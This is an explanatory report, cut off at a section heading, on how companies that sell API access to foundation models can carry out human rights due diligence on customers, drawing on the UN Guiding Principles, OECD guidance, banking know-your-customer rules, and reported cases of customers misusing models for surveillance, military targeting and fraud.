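# Human rights due diligence on customers who buy access to foundation models

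## What is sold when a company sells model access, and how can a customer harm people with it?

Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which a company finds, addresses, tracks and reports the harm to people that it is involved in. For a company that sells access to foundation models, this includes harm that customers do with the models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, with many uses. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, lists text synthesis, image manipulation and audio generation as examples. The best-known foundation models are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each of these companies is a provider, and a person or organisation that has an account with one is its customer. Customers often build products for others, so the end user may not be the customer.

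### The path of a request

A customer who buys model access can send text to a model over the internet through an API (application programming interface), but does not receive a copy of the model, which runs on computers operated by the provider or a cloud company. Suppose a letting agency has built a chatbot for people looking for a flat. When a visitor types a question, the agency's server adds its own instructions, and perhaps the earlier part of the conversation, and sends everything as one request. If the chatbot uses Claude, according to Anthropic's *API overview*, the agency must first have opened an account, and the request must carry a credential, usually an API key (a secret string that works much like a password). Anthropic's system matches the key to the account and returns the model's answer with a unique request number and the identifier of the organisation that owns the key.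 The visitor may never learn which model produced the answer, and Anthropic does not know the visitor's name unless the agency supplies it.

Who opened the account, how they pay and how much they use are among the ordinary commercial data the provider learns this way. Anthropic places each organisation on a usage tier that limits its monthly spending and requests per minute. When a customer asks for a higher tier, the provider has a natural opportunity to ask why.

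The text of prompts and responses is more revealing. By default, OpenAI logs it for up to 30 days to look for abuse, along with the results of its classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. But if a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

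Many business customers do not want their provider to hold such logs, and both companies offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider does not store requests and answers. Even then, Anthropic keeps the classifier results. Checking each request and then discarding it can miss misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. For this reason, Anthropic now requires 30 days' retention for its strongest models, listed in its *Covered Models*, although it offers eligible customers a temporary exemption for their internal applications. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Such an alert may be enough to justify closing an account, but it is much less useful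 for working out whom the customer has harmed.

A provider can also act on what it learns. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly scores high receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block one end user without cutting off the rest of the customer's business. To make blocking one user possible, the customer has to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each user. OpenAI recommends these codes but does not require them, and it tells customers to scramble the underlying name or email address first. If a customer has not used them, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation over suspicious cybersecurity activity. The triggers OpenAI describes for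 these measures are biology, chemistry and hacking. The same measures could presumably stop a customer who was profiling dissidents, but OpenAI did not design them for that purpose.

### Four routes to the same model

The discussion so far assumes that customers deal with the provider directly, but many do not. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the arrangements differ even within a single cloud company. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on one Amazon service, Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon processes it on another, Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reported that before June 2026, requests on Bedrock stayed inside Amazon's systems and model developers never saw them, a guarantee that helped the service pass customers' legal and procurement reviews. That changed with Claude Fable 5, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business,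 blocks unless the customer agrees to share data with the developer. Anthropic now states that the retained data on Bedrock stays in Amazon's environment. This is hard to reconcile with the data-sharing requirement unless the arrangement changed after the model's launch, and an outsider cannot easily tell who can read a Bedrock customer's prompts.

A third way to get access is through a reseller or a gateway. A developer using the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, sends requests with a Vercel key and can add an identifier for the end user, which Vercel passes on to OpenAI. Anthropic lets a platform register a profile for each end user, or for each company to which it resells Claude, and attach that profile to requests. In both cases, the provider learns about the end user from the intermediary.

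Finally, a model can run inside another firm's product. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by a nonprofit consultancy that advises large companies, traces a chain from the model's developer to a "downstream developer" who builds a product on it, then to the organisation that deploys the product, and then to the individual user. BSR observes that the developer has no commercial need to deal with the next firm in the chain beyond the sale itself. The problem is older than generative AI. For BSR's *Human Rights Assessment of the Software-as-a-Service Sector* (2022), the consultancy worked with seven sellers of online business software and found that they typically knew little about end use. Resellers stood in between, customers signed themselves up, and privacy features kept the seller out. (With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run,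 the developer may have no customer to check at all.)

### A service compared with a good

Hosted model access is a continuing service in which the provider's computers, or those of its cloud partner, answer every request. An arms maker, by contrast, cannot control how a rifle is used after delivering it. Software installed on the buyer's own machines is similar, because the seller can sue over a breach of the licence, but the program keeps running in the meantime.

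A provider can cut off access to a model within hours, as events in June 2026 showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that evening. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026). No manufacturer could recall a delivered weapon that quickly. Due diligence checks can therefore continue after the sale, and a provider who learns of an abuse cannot claim, as a rifle maker can, that it has no power to act.

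The power is imprecise, though. The order concerned foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to the models. Anthropic argued that the scope of the directive, which covered even its own non-citizen employees, left it no choice (Fortune, 2026). It probably could not reliably tell that evening which of its users were foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

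Withdrawing access also gets harder as a customer comes to depend on the model. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the American strikes on Iran in February 2026. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, wrote that the tool was already so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months. Even after withdrawing access, a provider cannot take back the model's earlier answers. A police force that used the model to obtain a list of names keeps that list after its account closes.

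### What customers have done

BSR measures harm against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. The people harmed often have no account with anyone in the chain and do not know that a model was involved.

States can use a model to watch and silence their critics. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement. According to CyberScoop, the user regularly asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations", which revealed a campaign to harass and silence critics of China at home and abroad. OpenAI's investigators then found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT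 refused when the user asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. In this case the model mostly helped edit reports about repression that other people carried out with other tools. Models were used more directly in an earlier case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that used its models to plan surveillance and profile critics. Such uses affect the right to privacy and freedom of expression, and also freedom of association where the aim is to keep people from organising.

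Armed forces can use a model to choose targets. Claude runs inside the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the American company Palantir. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Defense One (2026) reported 175 deaths, while *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) gave an estimate of 120 children killed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's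 policies because a human makes the final decision.

This does not show that Claude selected the school. Defense One stresses that the chatbot is one part of a larger system, and the error may have arisen elsewhere in it. But more than three months after the strike, the head of Anthropic, which developed the model, could not say whether Claude had selected the school. The right at stake is the right to life, although in war the laws of armed conflict largely decide when a killing is unlawful. Actors other than governments with contracts have also tried to use models for targeting. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an adversary with links to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

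Evidence is thinner on automated decisions about benefits, policing and migration. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) reports that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, uses Palantir software to track and round up immigrants. This is a documented case of software influencing decisions about people's liberty, but the involvement of a foundation model is not proven. For benefits, BSR offers only a hypothetical, in which welfare officials use generative AI in processes that affect applicants. The rights concerned would be liberty, privacy and equal treatment, and for benefits the right to social security. A model can infringe these rights without doing anything forbidden, for example if it is wrong more often about one group than another and nobody checks its output.

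Private customers can also use a model to harass or defraud people. OpenAI banned a network of accounts in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. The operators prompted ChatGPT by hand to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. Other accounts posed as law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Such fraud affects the right to property, which appears in the Universal Declaration but in neither covenant, and collecting intimate details affects the right to privacy.

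OpenAI's cases concern users of ChatGPT, its own chat product, where it deals with users directly and can usually read their conversations. An abuser who gets access through a reseller, or through a customer with zero data retention, is much less likely to appear in a threat report. The published cases therefore probably reflect where providers can look at least as much as where harm occurs.

### One product and many purposes

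Checking customers is difficult mainly because the provider sells one general-purpose product to a very large number of them, and harmful and harmless uses look alike from outside. By Anthropic's figure, Fable 5 alone had reached hundreds of millions of people when the company switched it off. As Olson points out, the model that helped with strikes on Iran also drafts marketing emails. The Chinese officer wanted help editing a report, which must be among the most common requests chatbots receive. A wedding planner and a secret police force may both need to match the names on two lists. It is just as easy to mistake a harmless customer for a harmful one, since a human rights group that documents torture may send text that reads far worse than anything the torturers send.

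Reading more of a customer's requests helps a provider only up to a point, because the customer's purpose may emerge over weeks or never appear in the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers combine models with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different companies' models at different stages, so each provider sees only part of the activity. In such cases, the provider does not know who the customer is, whom they work for or what they mean to do with the answers.

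Other industries have had to obtain that kind of knowledge, and three existing models for doing so could apply here. One is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to remedy. Human rights due diligence comes from these principles, under which what a company should do depends on its involvement in a harm and its leverage over whoever causes it.

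Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where the law requires banks to establish who a client is, who owns it and why it wants an account. Model providers have adopted small parts of these rules. In 2025 OpenAI began to verify the identity of organisations that use its API, but not of their individual users, an analyst told IT Brew (2025). TechRadar reports that Anthropic has started to ask some Claude users for a passport or driving licence before they can use certain capabilities.

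End-use checks are part of export control, including control of the arms trade. The exporter or its government asks who will use an item and for what. Under a catch-all control, even an unlisted item needs a licence if its expected use is dangerous or abusive. In the June 2026 directive, the US government applied export controls to a model that never leaves its provider's computers, but it did so on grounds of national security, not to protect people from customers.

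## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company whose customer may abuse human rights?

The main international standard on this question is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a professor and the UN Secretary-General's special representative, developed them over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. The 31 principles, each with a short commentary, set a standard of conduct for every company, whatever its size or industry, but they create no new obligations in international law.

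The Principles have three pillars: states' duty to protect human rights, companies' responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to remedy. The second pillar concerns a model provider most directly. Under it, a company should avoid infringing human rights and address any harm in which it is involved.

A company's responsibility does not depend on whether the state does its duty, and it goes beyond obeying national law. A model provider therefore does not meet it merely because a sale is legal, or because a customer's surveillance is legal in the customer's own country. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the second pillar, says that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset, so good works do not make up for harm. A provider that gives free access to human rights groups must still address what the police do with the access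 it sells them.

### Three ways to be involved in a harm

Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm that is directly linked to its operations, products or services by a business relationship, even if it has not contributed to that harm.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company's "activities" can include a failure to act. Its business relationships include customers, and the United Nations guide extends them to indirect relationships further along the value chain. A reseller's client is therefore within the scope of the provider's responsibility, even if the provider does not know the client's name.

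What a company should do depends on how it is involved:

| Involvement | Action on the harm | Remedy for victims |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause:** the company's own activities do the harm | Stop or prevent it | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| **Contribute:** the company does the harm together with others, or helps or encourages someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
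| **Directly linked:** a business partner does harm connected with the company's product or service, and the company has not contributed | Use its leverage to make the partner prevent or reduce the harm | No duty to provide a remedy, though the company may take part in one |

When a customer uses a model to persecute someone, the customer causes the harm, but the provider may have contributed to it or may only be linked to it. In one of the guide's examples of alleged contribution, a company gives a government data about internet users, which the government uses to trace and prosecute dissidents. In one of its examples of linkage, clinics use a company's medical scanners to identify female foetuses, which parents then abort. The scanner company is probably the closer parallel to a model provider, since it sells a tool with many proper uses and the buyer chooses an improper one.

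The Principles contain no precise test for telling contribution from linkage. The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), written for companies that develop, supply or use AI, provides one. Under this test, a company contributes if its activities cause, facilitate or incentivise someone else's abuse, or cause harm in combination with the activities of others. The contribution must be substantial, which rules out minor or trivial help.

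### How severe is the harm?

Severity determines how elaborate a company's checks should be and which problems it should deal with first. It depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how limited the ability is to restore victims to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before (irremediability). Money reduces irremediability only as far as it can restore victims to that situation.

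A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. The OECD's example of severe scale is an AI system that monitors a group's movements and habits so that someone can act against its members. Its example of severe scope is a biased welfare system whose recommendations lead a government to cancel payments to thousands of families. Listing twelve journalists for arrest would take a model very little work and affect few people, but it could be among the worst things a customer ever does with the model. A provider that focused its checks on its largest accounts could easily miss it.

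The United Nations guide gives likelihood less weight than ordinary risk management does. It treats severity as the predominant factor and uses likelihood mainly to help decide what to address first. The OECD gives likelihood somewhat more weight, and defines the significance of a harm as a function of its likelihood and severity. The difference could affect a provider's priorities. Fraud is presumably much more common among its customers than political persecution, so a provider that went mainly by likelihood would put nearly all its effort into fraud.

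### The steps of due diligence

The process starts with a public policy that states what the company expects from its staff and business partners. Under Principle 16, the most senior level of the company should approve this policy. The policy should also shape daily operations, including financial incentives. A provider does not meet this last requirement if its terms prohibit repression but it pays its sales staff only by revenue.

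Under Principles 17 and 18, the company should next assess who might suffer harm, which of their rights are at stake and how a proposed sale could affect them. It should do this before a new relationship begins, before major decisions such as a product launch, when circumstances change, and periodically after that. A model provider would have reason to reassess after a coup in a customer's country, or when it has a new model that is much better at analysing video. The company should consult the people who may be affected or, where it cannot, independent experts such as human rights defenders. A provider cannot realistically ask a dissident in hiding about a contract with the secret police, but it can ask an organisation that documents arrests in that country.

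Under Principle 19, someone with enough authority and budget has to be responsible for acting on the assessment's findings. What they should do depends on the company's involvement in the abuse and its leverage over the customer. If the trust and safety team finds an abusive customer but only the sales department can close the account, the assessment has achieved little.

Under Principle 20, the company should then track whether its response worked, using suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from the people affected. This is difficult for a model provider. Its logs may show what a customer asked for, but not what happened to the people named in the answer. Under zero data retention it may not have the text at all, and reading more of its customers' text would intrude on the privacy of innocent end users. Complaints could fill part of the gap. Under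 Principle 29, companies should set up or join a grievance mechanism, through which people who suffer harm can complain directly. But someone whom a police force has profiled may not know that a model was involved or which company provided it.

Under Principle 21, a company should be ready to explain how it deals with harm, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. If there is a risk of severe harm, it should publish formal reports. These must not endanger the victims or the company's staff, and the company may withhold legitimate commercial secrets. A list of banned accounts would not be enough, because it would not show how the provider decides whom to check.

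The last step is remedy, under Principle 22, which can be an apology, restoration of what the victim lost, compensation, medical or legal help, or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. Only a company that has caused or contributed to the harm has a responsibility to provide a remedy. If the company is merely linked to the harm, the OECD expects it to press its business partner to provide one. That pressure is worth very little to a victim whose persecutor is a government, so the victim's chance of a remedy depends largely on whether the provider contributed to the harm.

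### One provider and three customers

Suppose a provider sells API access to three companies. The first is a market research firm that wants to classify product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It has a clean record, and the request fits its business. Six months later, it starts using the same account to classify social media posts written by a government's critics, and sells the results to a ministry.

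The market research firm's provider is directly linked to this abuse but has probably not contributed to it, because it could not reasonably have foreseen it. The OECD reaches a similar conclusion in a scenario about a system that monitors workers' productivity through cameras, emails and internal messages. An academic institution obtains access for a study but also uses the system to watch its own employees without their consent. In the OECD's view, the developer did not substantially facilitate this, because the stated use was unlikely to do harm and the customer was not foreseeably high-risk. But once the market research firm's provider learns of the abuse, it should use its leverage to stop the firm.

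The second customer sells monitoring software to police forces. Human rights organisations have documented that police used its previous product to identify and arrest peaceful protesters. The company now wants a model that can summarise posts and match names across accounts. The provider sells it access on standard terms and makes no further checks.

In the OECD's scenario, the developer also supplies the same monitoring system to a company that has reportedly been fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. That company uses the system's analysis to help decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. The OECD considers the developer to have contributed to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm and its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and because the customer's record made the harm more likely.

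Only the reason about the customer's record clearly applies to a foundation model, since nobody designed the model for watching protesters. A bad enough customer may still suffice to make the provider a contributor to the abuse. The OECD suggests as much when it writes that contribution or linkage often goes with unmitigated risks in a product's design *or* with high-risk end users. The provider in this example knew, or could have found out with a simple search, what its customer's software had done before. One could nevertheless argue that the provider is merely linked to the abuse, because the model was not designed for it.

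Much then depends on whether the model helped substantially. The ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement mostly wanted reports edited. Any word processor could have done part of that work, and the repression would have gone ahead without the model. The second customer's product matches thousands of anonymous accounts to real names, and the police might not have found those people otherwise. On this reading, the model's provider has probably contributed to the arrests that follow.

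The third customer is a translation company with no known record of human rights abuse. After a year, a respected human rights organisation sends the provider documents showing that the company compiles files on exiled journalists for their home government. The provider thanks the organisation but does not act on the evidence, and it renews the contract.

On the day the letter arrives, the provider is still only linked to the abuse. It should investigate, and it can restrict or suspend the account in the meantime. But according to the OECD, a company's involvement can change over time. The OECD gives the example of a company that buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. If the buyer keeps buying and takes no steps to reduce the risk, it may go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. The same reasoning applies to a customer.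 Although the translation company has not changed its behaviour since the letter, the provider now knows about the abuse and continues to supply the means for it.

The guidance sets no deadline for this change. A provider can responsibly take a week to check whether the documents are genuine, but it is not acting responsibly if it is still reviewing the matter after six months and several arrests. The warning may also matter in court, because once the provider has received the letter, it can no longer say that it did not know. According to the United Nations commentary, most international criminal case law treats aiding and abetting as "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect" on a crime.

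A provider cannot avoid responsibility for the second customer by declining to search for its name, even though it would then never receive such clear evidence. The OECD asks companies to consider misuse that is reasonably foreseeable, not only misuse they have heard about, and under the Principles a company's activities include its omissions.

### Leverage and when to end a relationship

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever does the harm. A model provider can end its own part in the abuse within minutes by closing the customer's account, but this may not change the customer's conduct, since the customer may quickly switch to a rival's model and carry on. Leverage depends on how much the customer would lose by losing access. A provider has a lot of leverage over a customer that has built its whole product around the provider's model, and little over one that only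 needs summaries any model can write.

The OECD lists several ways to use leverage. A company can speak to the customer's senior management, write human rights conditions into the contract, make longer contracts depend on good conduct, approach regulators, or warn that it may end the relationship. After a sale, it can also restrict services that the system needs, such as updates or running servers. This is unusually effective with hosted access, where the servers are nearly the whole product. Intermediate measures include limiting the number of outputs, switching off certain capabilities or prohibiting certain uses. A company with too little influence of its own can act together with others, as far as competition law allows. Joint action would be particularly useful against customers who can easily switch providers.

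According to the United Nations commentary, a company that lacks leverage and cannot increase it should consider ending the relationship. It should first consider whether leaving would itself harm people. The OECD describes leaving as a last resort, suitable when attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or when the harm is severe enough to justify it. Staying will often be better if there is a realistic prospect of improvement.

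The preference for staying makes most sense for suppliers. If a clothing brand stops buying from a factory, the workers may lose their jobs, whereas few people are worse off when a secret police force loses access to a model. The case for staying is stronger if the customer also runs, say, a medical advice line on the model, but even then the provider may be able to block the abusive use and leave the advice line running.

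The Principles make some allowance for a relationship that is "crucial" to the company, such as one that provides an essential product or service with no reasonable alternative source. A large customer provides revenue, which may not count as such a product or service. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. As long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it must accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. The OECD suggests that the company also explain publicly why it has stayed.

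### What UN bodies have said about technology

The Principles were not written with AI in mind, but the UN human rights office has since applied them to technology companies in a paper on the risks of end use, published by its B-Tech project, and in a 2022 report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/50/56). Both start from the position that a technology company's responsibility extends to what customers do with its products.

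The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by its working group on business and human rights, is more recent but less directly relevant. It covers states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it, and deals mainly with systems built for specific tasks. It therefore applies to many API customers but not directly to the providers, although the working group notes that the responsibility to respect human rights covers every stage of an AI system's life.

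The working group's evidence helps to show which customers a provider should worry about. The group had received reports that China uses facial recognition to identify dissenters and ethnic minorities, and that AI has been used in India and the Philippines to identify human rights defenders, including Indigenous people. It also found that companies tend to pass responsibility to others in the chain. When Spain's football league was fined over biometric identification in stadiums, it replied that it was not processing the biometric data itself. A model provider and its customer could easily shift responsibility to each other in the same way, the provider because it did not choose the use and the customer because it did not build the model.

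### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The OECD's AI guidance is the most specific of these documents on what a provider should do about its customers. It builds on the OECD's *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, which are recommendations from governments to companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance for Multinational Enterprise* that the 2023 update of the guidelines clarified that due diligence covers the sale, licensing, trade and use of technology as well as its development.

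The guidance sorts companies into suppliers of inputs such as data and computing power, companies that develop and operate AI systems, and companies that use them. Model providers belong to the second group. A customer that adapts a model and builds its own system on it may belong there too, so it should also carry out due diligence. The OECD adds that companies should not shift their responsibility to others.

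For sales, the OECD recommends an escalation system that flags potentially high-risk sales without unnecessarily burdening the rest. The company sets criteria in advance, and a sale that meets them needs further checks before approval. The OECD lists relevant information but leaves the criteria themselves to the company. This information includes the type of user (such as law enforcement and intelligence agencies), the purpose, and the place of use, such as a conflict zone or a country with many human rights abuses. Of the three customers above, such a system would have held the sale to the monitoring company for further checks and let the other two through. That is reasonable at the point of sale, but it shows why checks have to continue afterwards.

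The OECD suggests training staff on end-use risks and making responsible conduct part of sales teams' incentives. Resellers and other sales partners should have contractual requirements, training and a channel for reporting risks to the company.

The OECD notes that companies might build the escalation system into their compliance work on export controls and sanctions, which already involves asking about buyers and destinations. This would save effort, but export rules and sanctions lists cover only some of the customers who abuse human rights. The OECD's guidance also mentions know-your-customer information, both as evidence for assessing a business partner and as a basis for restricting access to a system or to some of its capabilities. For example, a provider could sell ordinary text generation to almost anyone but ask many more questions before enabling large-scale analysis of faces.

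The OECD names foundation models as possible "control points". These are places in a value chain where relatively few companies deal with very many others, and which regulators and auditors already examine or soon will. The idea comes from supply chains, where a manufacturer that cannot inspect every mine can check whether the few smelters inspect them. In AI, a customer or investor could ask whether the model provider carries out due diligence, instead of investigating everyone connected with it. Because others may rely on the provider's checks, a provider whose checks exist only on paper would mislead many companies at once. Providers are still not responsible for everything that happens further along the value chain.

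In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a civil society network that had lobbied for strong text, considers the OECD's guidance useful but regrets that the final version does not identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The OECD explains that it deliberately favoured no particular list of risks so that the text would not go out of date. The guidance therefore has no list of customers that a provider should refuse.

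### Objections

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring Principle 19, and the OECD calls its own framework voluntary, but the United Nations guide says the responsibility to respect human rights is not optional. According to the guide, the responsibility exists whether or not a company has accepted it, national laws already enforce parts of it, and companies that fail to meet it can suffer legal, financial and reputational damage. Some countries have also made due diligence legally binding, and anyone can complain about a multinational to an OECD contact point.

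This reply is only partly convincing for model providers, because abuse can damage their reputation only if somebody finds out. Journalists can trace a shirt to a factory by its label, but a police file doesn't show which model helped to write it. Without a leak or the provider's own disclosure, the abuse may never have consequences for the provider.

Another objection is that a company that treats torture as a "risk" will estimate its probability, reduce it to an acceptable level and move on, as though a violation of someone's rights were just a number. One reply is that the word has a special meaning here. The OECD defines risk as the likelihood of harm to people, society and the environment, not to the company. The United Nations text also separates potential harm, which a company should prevent or reduce, from actual harm, which calls for a remedy. If a customer has already had someone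 arrested, the harm is actual, and the company can no longer treat it as a probability.

Still, the OECD advises companies to set "risk-tolerance thresholds" and suggests that they consider weighing a protective measure against the benefits of deploying the system. That may be sensible for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, but it is much less sensible for a customer that hunts dissidents, because the customer gets the benefits while other people suffer the harm. A provider could avoid this by deciding in advance that certain uses are unacceptable at any detectable probability.

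Finally, no company can investigate every customer, so the commentary to Principle 17 allows a company with a very large number of business relationships to identify the areas of greatest risk, for example by its clients' operating context or the product involved, and concentrate on those. The OECD considers such prioritization essential for general-purpose AI, where a company might be linked to harm by "hundreds or thousands" of business relationships, and it expects the company to justify its priorities and show progress against targets with dates. In practice, this would mean several tiers of checks, with most customers receiving the lightest.

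A provider that cannot check every customer should still check some, but how well it sets priorities depends on the information it has. If it sorts customers by country, industry and stated purpose, it relies largely on what they tell it, and a company that compiles files on journalists is unlikely to disclose that.

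## What can know-your-customer checks tell a provider, and what do they miss?

Banks also have customers who lie about who they are and what they want, and governments use know-your-customer (KYC) rules to address this. The international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. Member countries write the recommendation into their laws, which banks must follow.

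### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose a coffee importer wants to open a bank account. According to FATF's *Recommendation 10*, as published on the website of its Caribbean affiliate, CFATF, the bank must identify the company from independent documents and confirm that the person signing for it is authorized to do so. The bank must also find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, because a criminal can easily hide behind a respectable-looking firm. Finally, it must understand what the account is for.

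After the account opens, the bank keeps checking whether payments fit what it knows about the customer. If the coffee importer starts receiving large sums from strangers, the bank should find out why.

The bank checks riskier customers more closely. Warning signs include shareholders who stand in for someone else, an ownership structure too complicated for the business, and a country under sanctions. For such customers the bank applies enhanced due diligence. It may ask where the money comes from and why the customer wants to make a particular payment, search public sources, monitor the account more closely, and have senior managers approve the relationship. For low-risk customers it may verify identity later, or infer the purpose from the type of account.

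A bank that cannot complete its checks must refuse the account or close it. If it suspects money laundering, it must report this to the government's financial intelligence unit, and its staff must not tell the customer. If further questions would alert the customer, the bank may stop asking and file the report.

### What the checks cost and achieve

The financial sector's system of checks is expensive, and private firms pay for nearly all of it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on fighting financial crime in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers more than customer checks. Still, the US figure is about 180 times the $229 million that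 the 2024 federal budget allotted to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

It is much harder to measure how much crime the checks stop, because nobody can observe the laundering they deter. The American history that Egan and Heim recount gives some idea of when the rules work. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report large transactions, and most banks ignored it. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, some customers split their payments into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Shell companies remain a problem for FinCEN's investigators.

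Banks had a legal duty to check their customers and still did little until they faced a penalty, which makes it doubtful that model providers will check theirs voluntarily.

Penalties can also lead banks to turn away honest customers. A bank that keeps a money launderer as a customer risks a fine, whereas a bank that turns away an honest charity loses only some fees. Banks have therefore dropped whole groups of customers, such as money transfer firms and charities that work in war zones, a practice known as de-risking. FATF's standard partly addresses this by allowing lighter checks on limited products that bring more people into the banking system. A model provider under similar pressure would have the same reason to refuse everyone from a high-risk country.

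### From banks to computing power

Microsoft and several researchers had suggested know-your-customer checks for AI before Egan and Heim proposed a scheme for cloud companies that rent out AI chips. A cloud company would check any customer who rents enough computing power to train a leading model. They suggested a threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models reached at the time. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold without reading its data.

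The customer would supply its incorporation papers, the names of its directors, and its owners' birth dates, nationalities and home addresses. It would also describe its purpose in general terms. The cloud company would check these details against government registers, look for usage that did not fit the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Suggested signs of high risk include being on an American sanctions or export control list, having strong links to a "country of concern", and receiving funding from an unclear source.

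The scheme would catch few of the customers who pose human rights risks. Egan and Heim leave out inference, the running of a finished model, which is what an API customer buys. Their threshold makes sense for the danger they have in mind, which grows with the amount of computing, but repression does not depend on scale in this way. The suggested risk signs also mostly serve American security. Some companies are on the US export control list because of human rights abuses, but a police force in an allied country could torture prisoners without matching any of the signs.

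Egan and Heim acknowledge that a cloud company can collect statements of purpose but may find them hard to verify. They suggest looking at how the customer's chips are connected and how long they run, since different uses of AI tend to need different arrangements. That might help a cloud company distinguish training from other work, but it would not help a model provider tell whether a customer's file is about dissidents or sales leads.

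In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that resembled part of this scheme. According to BIS, the department's export control bureau, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run "Customer Identification Programs". The law firm Baker Botts explains that the duty to verify identity applied only to foreign customers. Cloud companies would also have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" of such training included awareness that it was highly probable, which regulators could infer from a company's wilful blindness.

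The rule has apparently never taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Even if finalized, the rule would have done little about abusive API customers. It was meant to protect the United States from foreign hackers, and it applied to renting out computers, not to selling a model's answers. It did not cover domestic customers. Without it, Amazon, Google and Microsoft can largely decide what to ask a business that wants to use a model through their clouds, as long as they comply with sanctions and export controls.

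### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask

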